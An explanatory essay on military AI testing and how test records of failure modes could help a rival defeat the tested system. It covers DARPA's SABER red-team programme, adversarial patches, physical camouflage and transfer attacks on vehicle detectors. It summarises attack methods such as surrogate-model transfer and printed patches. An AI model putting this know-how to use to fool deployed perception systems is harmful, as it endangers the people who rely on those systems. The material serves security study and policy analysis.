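# Military AI test failures as intelligence for defeating the tested system

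## What military AI tests record and who may see the results

Test and evaluation is the formal process armed forces use to measure how a system performs, both before and after they field it. When the system depends on artificial intelligence (AI), the process produces a record of situations in which the software gave a wrong label or made a bad decision. Engineers need that record to repair the system, and commanders need it to know when to leave the system switched off. Parts of the record would also help a rival state avoid accidents with its own AI, and parts might help it defeat the tested system. How much the record would help a rival do either depends on what it contains and who normally gets to read it.

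### Developmental tests, operational tests and red teams

In an invented example, an army is buying a small reconnaissance drone. A machine-learning model labels each vehicle in the drone's camera feed, for instance as a "tank" or "truck", and a soldier on the ground decides what to report.

Developmental testing shows whether the design meets its requirements and what needs fixing, while engineers can still change it. Test teams try the model on stored images, then fly the drone over a range with parked vehicles and compare the model's labels with the actual vehicles. Operational testing shows whether a unit can do its job with the drone. Ordinary soldiers fly it in conditions as close as possible to a real deployment, with dust, bad radio links and an opposing force.

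A red team is a group of testers who act as the opponent and search for ways to make the system fail. They look for the conditions in which it does worst, unlike an ordinary test plan, which samples the conditions soldiers will probably meet. For the drone, they might hide vehicles, interfere with the camera or tamper with the model's training images. Red-teaming can happen during developmental or operational testing.

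In practice the stages overlap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the main American guidance on the subject, asks for a continuum of testing from the earliest designs onward rather than a series of separate events. Findings therefore accumulate over years.

### What a finding contains

A failure-mode finding is a test record that links a condition to a wrong behaviour. Suppose the army's testers fly 2,000 passes over parked vehicles. In 80 passes, a tank stands in the shade of a tree line within an hour of sunrise, and the model labels it "truck" 31 times. In the other 1,920 passes, the model mislabels a vehicle 58 times.

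The condition here is a tank in tree shade just after sunrise. Testers could also accurately record it as "poor light", but that would be too vague to help an engineer much. The wrong behaviour is the label "truck". Giving no label at all would have different consequences, because a soldier who sees "truck" on the screen may stop looking.

At the tree line, the model errs in 31 of 80 passes, or 39%. With so few passes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 50%, so a careful tester reports the number of trials as well as the percentage. Elsewhere the model errs about 3% of the time. The error rate over all 2,000 passes is about 4.5%, which is correct but doesn't show the much higher rate at the tree line.

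A finding may include a suspected cause. If a model misses tanks in low light, for example, its training images may have included few examples of them in those conditions, or it may have come to depend on the hard shadow that a hull casts in full sun. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and testers often can't tell which is right. The Department of Defense acknowledges that techniques for explaining a model's outputs help only some of the time.

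Failures also differ in whether testers can reproduce them. If they repeat the flight a week later, they may be unable to recreate the condition exactly, or they may recreate it as well as anyone could and get the right label. The second outcome is common enough with learned models to be a problem, because a tiny change in the image can flip the output. A failure counts as a failure mode only if it recurs under a condition someone can describe. A single wrong label that nobody can reproduce may still point to a weakness that the testers have not yet described.

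### Why testers find what designers did not expect

In conventional software, a programmer writes rules that a tester can read. Developers of a machine-learning model instead run a training process that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and unlike the coefficients in an ordinary regression, they rarely have a plain meaning. A tester therefore cannot look up how the model will behave near a tree line, for example, because no one wrote a rule for it.

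The Department of Defense contrasts machine learning with physical equipment. An aircraft has a performance envelope, a range of altitudes, speeds and weather within which its behaviour changes smoothly, and engineers know where the exceptions lie. Its performance changes abruptly near Mach 1, for example, for reasons they understand from physics. For most machine learning, engineers have no theory for predicting where performance will change abruptly. Poor performance can also occur intermittently in the middle of the ordinary operating range, not just at its edges.

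This undermines a standard way of planning tests, called design of experiments, in which testers choose a spread of conditions, measure performance at each, and interpolate between them. If the drone labels tanks correctly from 300 metres and from 600 metres, they assume it will also do so from 450. That kind of assumption is sound for fuel consumption but may be false for a learned classifier, and the department warns that such methods tend to overestimate how predictable the system is and to miss its worst behaviour. It recommends adding red-teaming and automated searches that use the result of each trial to choose the next. Because these methods deliberately look for failures, the test records will contain worse and more specific cases than an ordinary test plan would produce.

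A failure can also come from the goal that developers set. The guidebook's example is a hypothetical detector of chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the developer for catching every attack, training will penalize misses heavily and false alarms will climb, possibly until soldiers can't use the device. This failure happens without any bug in the code, because the contract's goal doesn't match the mission's needs.

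### What current guidance asks testers to write down

The 2025 guidebook advises government test teams, and the Department of Defense describes it as a first release that reflects the current consensus among testers. It recommends separate accounts of average and worst-case performance, which will often need different methods. It also recommends that testers describe the system's limitations, diagnose defects serious enough to need correction, and explain the boundaries of acceptable performance, however irregular, in terms operators can use.

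Some of the record comes from the developers. The department considers it best practice for them to supply two short documents, a model card and a data card. The model card gives the type of model, its intended uses and its known shortcomings. The data card describes where the training data came from, how the developers processed them and what they lack. Testers use both to decide which weaknesses to test for. If the drone's data card listed few images from early morning, they would test it along the tree line at that hour.

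Two further requests make the record larger and more revealing. The first concerns systems with runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the learned model and hands control to a simpler, more dependable one when the model looks untrustworthy. Testers have to check whether the monitor recognises those moments and whether the backup works, so their notes cover the weak spots of both the model and the monitor. The second is to preserve the whole record of a system's reliability, which the department wants partly because errors in learned systems do not follow the failure statistics of parts that wear out. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons also requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly when it misbehaves, and the department expects the accumulated findings of developmental testing to make this easier to prove.

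Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, invited their audience in mid-2025 to help write a second version of the guidebook. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, lists only the February 2025 edition. The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has issued newer guidance on related testing. It published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September 2025, and its manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect on 25 February 2026.

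### SABER and the operational red team

Researchers have known since about 2014 that they can manipulate a learned model by altering its input. Most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where the attacker could inspect the model and control every pixel. Laboratory results don't establish whether the same attacks would work on a moving vehicle, through glare and rain, against a system whose internals the attacker has never seen. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concludes on its *SABER* page that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

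In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA set out to build a model red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on the learned model, hacking and electronic warfare. The attacks have to work through the AI, so directly taking over a vehicle's steering does not count.

The plan has two exercises, the first against a self-driving ground vehicle and the second against a rotary-wing drone. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager's briefing to bidders, scheduled each as a nine-month sprint with four experiments, the first of which only establishes a baseline. He also gave the formula for scoring the red team:

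$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

In the ground exercise, $P$ is the vehicle's average speed under attack divided by its speed when nobody interferes. $T$ and $C$ are the time and the cost of producing the attack, each on a normalised scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. In an invented example, an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so $P$ is 0.5. If $T$ and $C$ are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, $R$ is 2. An attack that takes the same time and money but slows the vehicle to 5 kilometres an hour gives a $P$ of 0.25 and an $R$ of 2.4. This is a 20% improvement, which is the gain over the baseline that DARPA set for the third experiment.

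So a SABER record shows how long a failure takes to bring about and what it costs, which the drone finding did not. It should also show how much inside knowledge an attacker needs, because the organisers will vary the red team's access to its target, from full view of the model to almost none. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that making the tested systems more robust falls outside the programme, although the red team will pass its feedback to the teams that own them. When a bidder asked about ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that these are "certainly within scope". The agency evidently expects what it learns by attacking American systems to be useful against foreign ones.

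DARPA has been slow to award SABER contracts. It gave BAE Systems $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026, according to an award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). On 4 May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24-month schedule runs from about then, the exercises will continue into 2028.

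### Who may read the results

DARPA published SABER's schedule, scoring formula and choice of targets, but it restricts access to the results. It runs SABER as a Secret-level programme, requires everyone who attends the exercises to hold a security clearance, and reviews any paper before the programme's researchers may submit it for publication.

The legal basis for this kind of secrecy is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The order lists the subjects that American officials may classify, including the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security. The official must also have reason to expect that disclosure would damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. Officials may also classify a compilation of facts that are harmless individually. Under these rules the army could probably defend a Secret marking on the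 tree-line finding, but it would have more difficulty defending one on the statement that it tests drones at dawn.

The government restricts some information without classifying it, under the label "controlled unclassified information". The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, issues its annual report in a public version and a controlled version, which includes details that the public one omits. Full results on a single weapon go to the people who make decisions about it. When the office finished its multi-year operational test of the F-35 fighter in early 2024, its director shared the results with department leaders and members of the congressional defence committees before the decision on full-rate production.

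Guidance on test methods is shared much more widely than test results. The Department of Defense cleared its guidebook on AI testing for unlimited distribution, so anyone may read it, including a rival's test officers.

### Why anyone would share with a rival

The case for telling a rival more about testing starts from the risk of accidents. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made it in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that machine-learning systems can perform well in trials and then fail badly when conditions change. States that fear falling behind may cut testing short to field such systems first, which pushes others to hurry too. The systems are also sent where hostile forces already meet. A human crew can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while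 an autonomous vehicle follows its programming, and if it fires, the other side can't easily tell a malfunction from an order. On this view, every state has some interest in how well its rivals test their systems.

Horowitz and Scharre look for remedies among confidence-building measures, steps rival states take to lower the risk of unintended war, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. For AI, they suggest, among other things, that states publish details of how they test military systems while withholding details of specific technical capabilities. As a precedent, they cite the United States, which urges other states to conduct rigorous legal reviews of new weapons but does not release its own reviews of particular weapons. They propose examining the idea but do not advocate adopting it.

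Horowitz and Scharre also named the measure's main drawback. If it works, potential adversaries learn to test better and field more effective AI. They thought a state could reduce this risk by describing only its bureaucratic procedures at a high level. But they accepted that any measure that improves a rival's testing has this problem, and that a government would have to weigh whether a rival with better AI or one with unsafe AI is the greater danger to it.

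That drawback concerns the rival's equipment, whereas disclosing a failure finding puts one's own equipment at risk. This is the sharper form of what writers on arms control call the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose the army with the hypothetical drone tells a rival that it flies test passes at dawn and employs a red team. The rival may copy these practices and end up with a better drone. If the army shares the tree-line finding instead, the rival's drone may not improve, but its tank crews will know where to park in the early morning, at least until the army's engineers retrain the model.

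## How a failure record becomes a way to defeat the system

Testers record a condition and an error rate so that engineers can repair the model. A rival army decides where its own vehicles stand, when they move and what covers them. For some findings, that is enough control to recreate the condition in which the model fails.

### From a finding to a changed habit

In the invented drone trial, the model labelled 39% of tanks "truck" when they stood in tree shade just after sunrise. A rival officer who obtains this finding first needs a condition precise enough to act on, and this one gives a place and a time that can go directly into an order to tank crews.

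The officer then asks whether the crews can produce the condition. They can't control when the sun rises, but they can choose where to be when it does, which works just as well. Terrain may still rule the idea out, since an army in open desert has no tree line.

Next the officer weighs the drawbacks of keeping tanks among trees. The tanks are not advancing while they wait, they may have a poor field of fire, and a radar may find them anyway. DARPA's scoring formula for its SABER red team penalises time and money, presumably for a similar reason, since an attack that is too slow or too expensive is of little use in a battle.

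Finally, the finding has no effect on any battle until the crews change where they park. Even then, a soldier watching the drone's feed may catch the model's mistakes. If the soldier caught half of the wrong labels, the 39% would fall to about 20%. How often soldiers would catch them is uncertain. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of an expert report for the US Air Force, researchers do not yet understand well how attacks on a model affect the people who work with it.

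A rival's equipment and terrain determine whether it can produce the condition under which the system failed, and how easily. The test record doesn't cover the rival's equipment or terrain, so an army also needs an estimate of the rival's capabilities to judge the danger of disclosing a finding. A finding that is useless to one neighbour may be valuable to another.

### The failure rate when an opponent chooses the conditions

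Let $p(c)$ be the rate at which the system fails in condition $c$, and let $q(c)$ be the share of occasions on which that condition occurs when nobody is trying to cause trouble. The ordinary failure rate is the sum

$$\sum_c q(c)\,p(c)$$

so each condition counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Now let $F$ be the feasible set, meaning the conditions that an opponent can bring about or wait for. An opponent who can choose freely from $F$ gets a failure rate of

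$$\max_{c \in F} p(c)$$

The frequencies $q(c)$ no longer appear, so a condition that almost never occurs by chance matters as much as a common one, provided the opponent can produce it.

The following numbers are invented. A recognition model is used to detect vehicles in four conditions, and a failure means it misses one.

| Condition | Share of occasions | Failure rate | Contribution to the ordinary rate |
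|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 70% | 2% | 1.40 points |
| Rain | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Smoke | 10% | 10% | 1.00 point |
| Partial concealment | 5% | 60% | 3.00 points |
| All conditions | 100% | | 6.15% |

The system ordinarily fails 6.15% of the time. An opponent who can always use partial concealment raises the failure rate to 60%. An opponent who can create any of the four conditions but doesn't know which is worst, and so picks one at random, raises it to 19.25%, the unweighted average of the four rates.

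An adversary who can set the conditions, but doesn't know which one to choose, raises the failure rate from 6.15% to 19.25%, because concealment then comes up a quarter of the time instead of a twentieth. Knowing which condition to set raises the rate by another 40.75 points, to 60%. Only this second gain comes from the test record, and readers could not see it in a report that gave the 6.15% alone.

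Assuming that the opponent chooses conditions at random probably underrates them. Soldiers hid their vehicles long before vision models existed, and an experienced officer would favour concealment without reading the record. If such an officer chose concealment 70% of the time and each of the other conditions 10% of the time, the average failure rate would be 43.7%, and the record would add only 16.3 points. The record would add more if it showed a failure in tree shade just after sunrise, which is much harder to guess. If two findings have the same failure rate, it is more dangerous to disclose the one that would surprise an experienced soldier.

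The 60% may also be too high or too low. On the test range, vehicles were concealed by chance or by the testers' arrangement, and an opponent who conceals them deliberately may do it better or worse. The opponent may also succeed only part of the time. If it conceals its vehicles half the time and the other half follows the ordinary mix, the failure rate is about 33%.

Cost can also make the worst condition a poor choice for the opponent. If $L$ is what the opponent loses when the model recognises a vehicle and $k(c)$ is the cost of producing condition $c$, it does best to choose the condition with the largest value of

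$$L\,p(c) - k(c)$$

Suppose $L$ is 100 and the opponent's penalty is 55 for concealment, which delays a convoy, 3 for smoke and 0 for a clear view. Concealment then scores 5, smoke 7 and a clear view 2. The opponent uses smoke, which gives a failure rate of 10%, even though it has read that concealment gives 60%. If the penalty for concealment fell enough, for example because the convoy no longer had to hurry, the opponent would switch to concealment.

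The Pentagon's guidebook recommends a separate worst-case figure, which engineers use to decide what to repair first. The same figure is close to $\max p(c)$, the highest probability of failure under any condition, and an opponent only has to rule out the conditions it can't produce.

### Random failures and inducible failures

An inducible failure is one that an opponent can cause on purpose by creating the condition that triggers it. A random failure occurs unpredictably. If the model in the example missed 6.15% of vehicles with no pattern, an opponent who learned this could expect about 6 vehicles in 100 to go unrecognised but couldn't tell which ones, so the opponent would have no reason to change any crew's orders.

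Looking again is one of the easiest remedies an army has, but it works much less well against a condition that an opponent keeps in place than against random failures. Suppose the drone flies past each vehicle three times. If random failures on separate passes are independent, all three passes fail about once in 4,300 cases. If the vehicle is concealed and the passes are independent, all three fail 21.6% of the time. But the same branches cover the same tank on every pass, so the failures will tend to occur together, and the true figure could be as high as 60%.

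The National Academies define "AI corruption" to include both accidental and deliberate causes. Accidental causes include heavy rain or fog that distorts the sensor's input. The Academies also attribute errors to dirt that slowly degrades the sensor and to training a model without any data from below-freezing weather. Deliberate causes include camouflage, concealment and deception, which an opponent can use even when the system's network defences are strong.

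Some of these conditions change category depending on the opponent. An army that holds the initiative can choose to attack in freezing weather, but an army under attack has to fight in whatever weather there is. A dirty lens stays close to random for every opponent, because none of them can know which drone has one. A finding about dirty lenses might therefore help a rival prevent an accident with its own drones, but it would give the rival very little to use against the tested ones.

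Someone who could inspect the model might also be able to cause the label flips that testers fail to reproduce, by using an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that the model misclassifies it. The National Academies found that existing research on attacking AI considers attackers with unimpeded access to the model, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections. They allowed for exceptions, including attacks developed on a more accessible model that also work on the target. But if outsiders mostly lack access, a written record of where the model fails becomes more significant, because it would give them some of the information they could have gained by inspecting the model.

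In the war in Ukraine, the Russians could cause a failure through radio rather than vision, by cutting the link between a drone and its remote pilot wherever their jammers reached. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes the reported Ukrainian answer, in which the pilot hands control to a vision model before the drone comes within jamming range. The model locks on to the target in the camera image, so cutting the link no longer stops the drone. An opponent would now want to know when the vision model loses its target.

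### What the record saves an opponent

An opponent can look for weaknesses without a test report, but the search takes many trials. Suppose light, weather, distance, viewing angle and background might each matter, and each comes in four varieties. That makes 1,024 combinations. Ten trials of each would take 10,240 trials, and ten is too few to measure a failure rate well. An opponent with the record can start with a combination known to cause failure and run a few dozen trials to confirm it. A clever searcher would not try every combination, so the real saving is smaller than these numbers imply, but it is still large because the testers have already done the searching with direct access to the system.

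The National Academies warn that an adversary could exploit a system's training and test data without tampering with them. The adversary could use the data to find manipulations that make the system fail in deployment, even if it performed properly in its tests. To prevent this, the Academies want developers to isolate the model, the test data and the testing tools. A documented failure mode saves the adversary more work than raw data would, because the analysis is already done.

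The record also replaces trials against the real system. A rival army does not usually own the drone it wants to defeat. An outsider can in principle learn about a model by collecting its responses to many inputs, and the National Academies describe attacks that recover information about training data in this way. But an opponent has few chances to do this with a drone over a battlefield. Each trial puts a vehicle at risk, and a run of odd trials may alert the drone's owners to the weakness. The opponent could build a surrogate model to stand in for the drone's own, but it could not be sure how closely the two matched.

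A failure record also shows whether a trick fooled the system. An opponent can rarely learn this in the field, because it can't see the label on the other side's screen. If nobody attacks a hidden tank, the system may have failed to recognise it, or the other army may have recognised it but had no ammunition to spare.

An opponent would be slow to learn from combat alone whether its concealment works, as an example with invented numbers shows. The opponent starts out thinking there is an even chance that it works. If it does, the model misses 60% of hidden tanks; if not, the model misses 2%, the same as in a clear view. The army using the model attacks 30% of the tanks the model recognises. A hidden tank then escapes attack 88% of the time if concealment works and about 71% of the time if it doesn't. One tank that escapes should raise the opponent's confidence only from 50% to about 55%,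 and it would take fourteen in a row to raise it above 95%. The testers compared each label with the vehicle that was actually there, so the opponent could learn from one line of their record what it would otherwise have to infer from the tanks that survived.

Exercises can supply the same certainty. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the Red side set out decoy guns and false signatures of units and troops. The Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected these false targets, and Blue gave away its firing positions by shooting at them. Blue seemed to have won until exercise control stopped the exercise and revealed that Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. This confirmed to Red that its deception had worked, at least against Chinese sensors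 and software. In a war, Red would have had no exercise control to confirm the result, and a foreign army's sensors might have behaved differently.

### Evidence that armed forces want this knowledge

Chinese military writers openly discuss how to defeat an enemy's AI. Defense One reports that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) trains troops to fight an enemy's AI models as well as its soldiers, which it calls "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, divided this kind of warfare into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that attacking all three at once was the most reliable approach. Attacks on data include feeding false information to the enemy's sensors and corrupting the data used to train its models. Attacks on algorithms exploit weak spots in a model's reasoning, and attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to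 floods of electronic noise.

PLA commentary urges planners to defeat enemy algorithms by, among other things, testing how those algorithms make decisions. A planner following this advice against an American system would have to search for its weaknesses from the outside, and an American test report would remove much of that work.

China's work on decoys and deception appears to go beyond theory. In August 2023, according to Defense One, a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. Several Chinese companies sell decoys and camouflage, and others sell software that generates test cases to fool a model and measures its robustness. The companies market the software as defensive, but Defense One notes that it also builds the skills needed to attack someone else's model. On 1 January 2026, an article in *People's Daily*, the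 Communist Party's newspaper, presented AI-generated decoys as a countermeasure against AI-powered electronic warfare, according to a summary by Chinascope.

The PLA also expects adversaries to exploit weaknesses in its AI systems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles that PLA-affiliated journals published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with public statements by senior officers. Chinese authors worried that adversaries might plant or exploit hidden backdoors in PLA systems, or deceive them with fake signals, maps and videos. They also worried about errors so unlike human ones that users would not imagine them and would therefore overlook them. An opponent with a record of such errors would know about failures that the system's own users did not expect.

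Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute have responded with a framework for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are. If the PLA applies it, the assessments will be the Chinese counterpart of the American test record, and American planners would have the same reasons to want them.

Wang and colleagues warn that academic journals may not represent what the PLA does. They found conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate many machines, but no concrete applications. Newspapers promote official positions and may leave out weaknesses. The writing is therefore good evidence of what Chinese officers and researchers think worth pursuing, but much weaker evidence of what their units can do. The Zhurihe exercise and the drone drills provide evidence somewhat closer to practice, but official accounts of an army's successful exercises also call for some caution.

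American writers want the same kind of knowledge about China. The C4ISRNET opinion article *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) called for a doctrine of AI countermeasures. One of its proposals relies on Conway's law, the observation that organisations build systems that mirror their own lines of communication. On this reasoning, an analyst who knew how a Chinese developer organised its work could better guess where its product was weak. This indirect method presumably appeals partly because analysts lack the direct evidence that a test record would provide.

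Grossman and Goldman argue in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that degrading an adversary's analytics is as important as improving one's own. Goldman is a strategist at the National Security Agency. They list common reasons why military AI projects fail, such as poor data, inaccurate models and inadequate user training, and add that an adversary can attack every step of building and deploying a model. Much of what a programme office records about its own difficulties could therefore interest an opponent, including entries unrelated to computer vision or data labels.

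None of these sources documents a case in which one state obtained another's AI test findings and used them in battle. A state that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence either way. States and their suppliers already act as if the danger were real. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that governments hesitate to publicise where they use AI in diplomacy and security, and that developers are under commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures. They add that ministries and allies often depend on the same vendors and families of models, so their systems may fail in the same way. A finding about one country's system could then be used against its allies too.

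## Perception failures and how far they carry over to fielded systems

A test report covers one version of a system on one test range. An opponent who wants to use it has to count on the same failure happening in the field, possibly with a newer model, at a greater distance and in worse weather. Researchers have measured how well image-recognition failures carry over under such changes, though mostly with civilian images and often in laboratories.

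### How an image detector goes wrong

An image detector draws a box around each object it finds in a camera frame and gives the box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers set a threshold, and the software shows only the boxes that score above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a tank in the open scores 0.92. Branches over its turret might lower the score to 0.55, but the soldier watching the screen would still see the box. A little haze could then lower the score to 0.45, and the box would disappear. Testers who log only hits and misses would record a failure in haze, although the branches caused most of the drop in score.

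The score depends on patterns that the model picked up from its training images, which might be quite different from those a person uses to recognise a tank. Objects that look unlike anything in those images are therefore a common cause of failure. The National Academies point out that models cannot reliably detect when data is unfamiliar, so the software may give a wrong answer where a person would hesitate. An opponent that knows what the training images lacked can exploit this without knowing any machine learning.

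Sensors can also perform worse even when the object looks ordinary. In the transcript of a panel at the think tank CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the US Army's chief of staff, recalled that optics react badly when light bounces off moisture and sand. He said people learned this on deployment and did not talk about it in laboratories.

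To make an adversarial example, an attacker calculates which changes to an image would most alter the model's answer, then makes them. Early versions slightly altered every pixel of a digital image, while later ones placed a conspicuous printed pattern, called a patch, in the scene. The National Academies cite a classifier that mistook altered stop signs for speed limit signs.

These causes can combine, as they may have done at the tree line in the invented drone trial. They also differ in how much a written report of them helps an opponent. Any army with nets and snow can act on a report that a model misses tanks under snow-covered nets. An opponent who reads that a printed pattern cut detections by 80% learns that such a pattern exists but still has to produce one. With adversarial examples, the sensitive items are the pattern and the model that the testers used to calculate it.

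### Transfer from one model to another

Attackers do best when they have a copy of the target model, which researchers call white-box access. Without a copy, which is the black-box case, they can build a surrogate model, calculate an adversarial example on it, and try that example on the target. An attack that also works on the target is said to transfer.

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that transfer is common, even between models that rest on different mathematical principles. They used their own surrogate models to mislead classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that transfer occurs because image collections contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do correlate with a label such as "cat". Two models trained on similar images will probably both rely on these patterns, so a change that disturbs them misleads both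 models.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a model misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the wrong class the model had chosen. They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled pictures alone, and it still did much better than chance on ordinary ones. If they are right, an army that replaces its model but keeps similar training data may also keep some of the old weaknesses.

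In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much inside knowledge of a model helps an attacker. They trained a small model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, until it labelled 73% of them correctly. They then attacked it with varying knowledge of its training data, architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and parameters.

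| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing about the model made it almost useless. Full knowledge lowered its accuracy by only another 10 points, so secrecy about the model protected it very little in this experiment.

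The setting favoured the attacker, though. The attacker could change every pixel of the digital image, which an army hiding a truck cannot do. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that the attacker's surrogate may have closely resembled the target. When they blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate an attacker with a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%, but a real rival's images would probably differ from the army's in many more ways than sharpness.

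They still advise the Pentagon to protect its training data and model parameters, because an attacker who lacks any of these must spend more time and money. They concede in a note that having this information gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this case, and that the cost of protecting it should also be considered.

Keeping spare models did not help in tests. An army could split its training data three ways, train a model on each part, field one, and replace it if its parameters leaked. Whoever had the parameters would then lose white-box access to the fielded model, but each of the three models scored only 10–12% under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

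### Recent studies of vehicles and people

Attacks on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a camera looking down at a vehicle. Woo and Lee (2026) tested a more relevant case in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, after tuning it on overhead pictures of cars. They had full access to the model and tried patches on the car's roof and on the ground around it.

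In digital images, patches around the car worked best, cutting the detector's score by 85.51%. When the team printed the patches and tested them outdoors, those on the roof were more reliable, reducing the score to between 0.197 and 0.343 of its normal level. An opponent who had only the digital results would therefore choose the wrong placement. The team also simulated weather while designing the patches, expecting this to make them sturdier, but it didn't necessarily help and could make them worse.

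Whether a lower score causes a missed vehicle depends on the detector's threshold. If the tank's usual score of 0.92 were multiplied by 0.343, it would fall to about 0.32. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss the tank. One with a threshold of 0.3 would still show it, but would also produce more false alarms. Woo and Lee describe full access as a way of finding the upper bound of the detector's vulnerability, so an attacker without that access should expect to do worse.

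*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes camouflage designed to fool detectors while looking natural to people. The team, which includes researchers from the US Army's research laboratory, edited photographs taken from the ground and from overhead. The edits cut a standard measure of detection accuracy by more than 38%. The researchers report that the camouflage also worked on detectors they had no access to, but they describe its transfer to the physical world only as "promising".

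They also explain why much of the earlier vehicle camouflage may work less well than expected outdoors. Researchers usually develop it in a simulator that supplies the vehicle's exact shape, the camera position and the lighting, but an army in the field doesn't know any of these precisely. Crews using camouflage matched to the vehicle's immediate surroundings would have to repaint the vehicle each time it moved.

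*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes vehicle camouflage that was developed with full access to YOLOv3 and then tested on other detectors to which the attack had no access. Most of this work took place in a driving simulator. The real-world test used patterns printed on 1:24 scale models of an Audi, which are about 20 centimetres long. Filming a model car does not reproduce the air and dust between a drone and a tank, or the drone's vibration.

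Other papers make stronger claims for transfer. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches developed on two detectors substantially degraded the performance of others, and printed versions still worked when photographed. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its clothing patterns defeated eight detectors of people seen from drones. By contrast, *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which is aimed at defence surveillance, explicitly does not claim to hide anyone in the physical world, because the effects of printing, colour and fabric folds remained untested.

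The evidence that attacks transfer between models is therefore stronger than the evidence that they transfer from digital tests to the field, and an opponent usually needs both kinds of transfer. Published results may also overstate how well attacks work. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but failed with some, and they suspect that researchers had picked the best examples. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that attacks from academic papers may fail in real situations.

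### RAND's trial in the desert

Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches that an enemy might use to hide a valuable asset from American surveillance. They drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert while a drone filmed it from altitudes of up to 400 feet. They ran the footage through three detectors, each trained on a different collection of images. They assumed the enemy had complete knowledge of every detector, which is the best case for an attacker.

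When the team pasted patches into digital images, detection fell almost to zero for all three detectors. Outdoors, the printed patches caused errors only at low altitude. At about 100 feet, for example, detectors boxed the Jeep as two separate objects. The patches failed much above that height because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

The detectors were poor even without patches, which makes the result harder to interpret. Two were trained on images of towns rather than deserts, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. Even so, all three located the Jeep in most frames without patches.

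A patch is less effective at a distance because it covers fewer pixels. With the same lens, a pattern covers a sixteenth as many pixels at 400 feet as at 100 feet. Military sensors may be much further away, and RAND's comparison includes a standoff distance of 250 kilometres. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a useful patch would need to be at least the size of a football field. Only a fixed or nearly fixed site could use a patch that large, and analysts might notice it.

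They also argue that even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, a detector running at 30 frames a second would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. As they acknowledge, this assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Successive frames would tend to fail together, like the drone's repeated passes over a hidden tank, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

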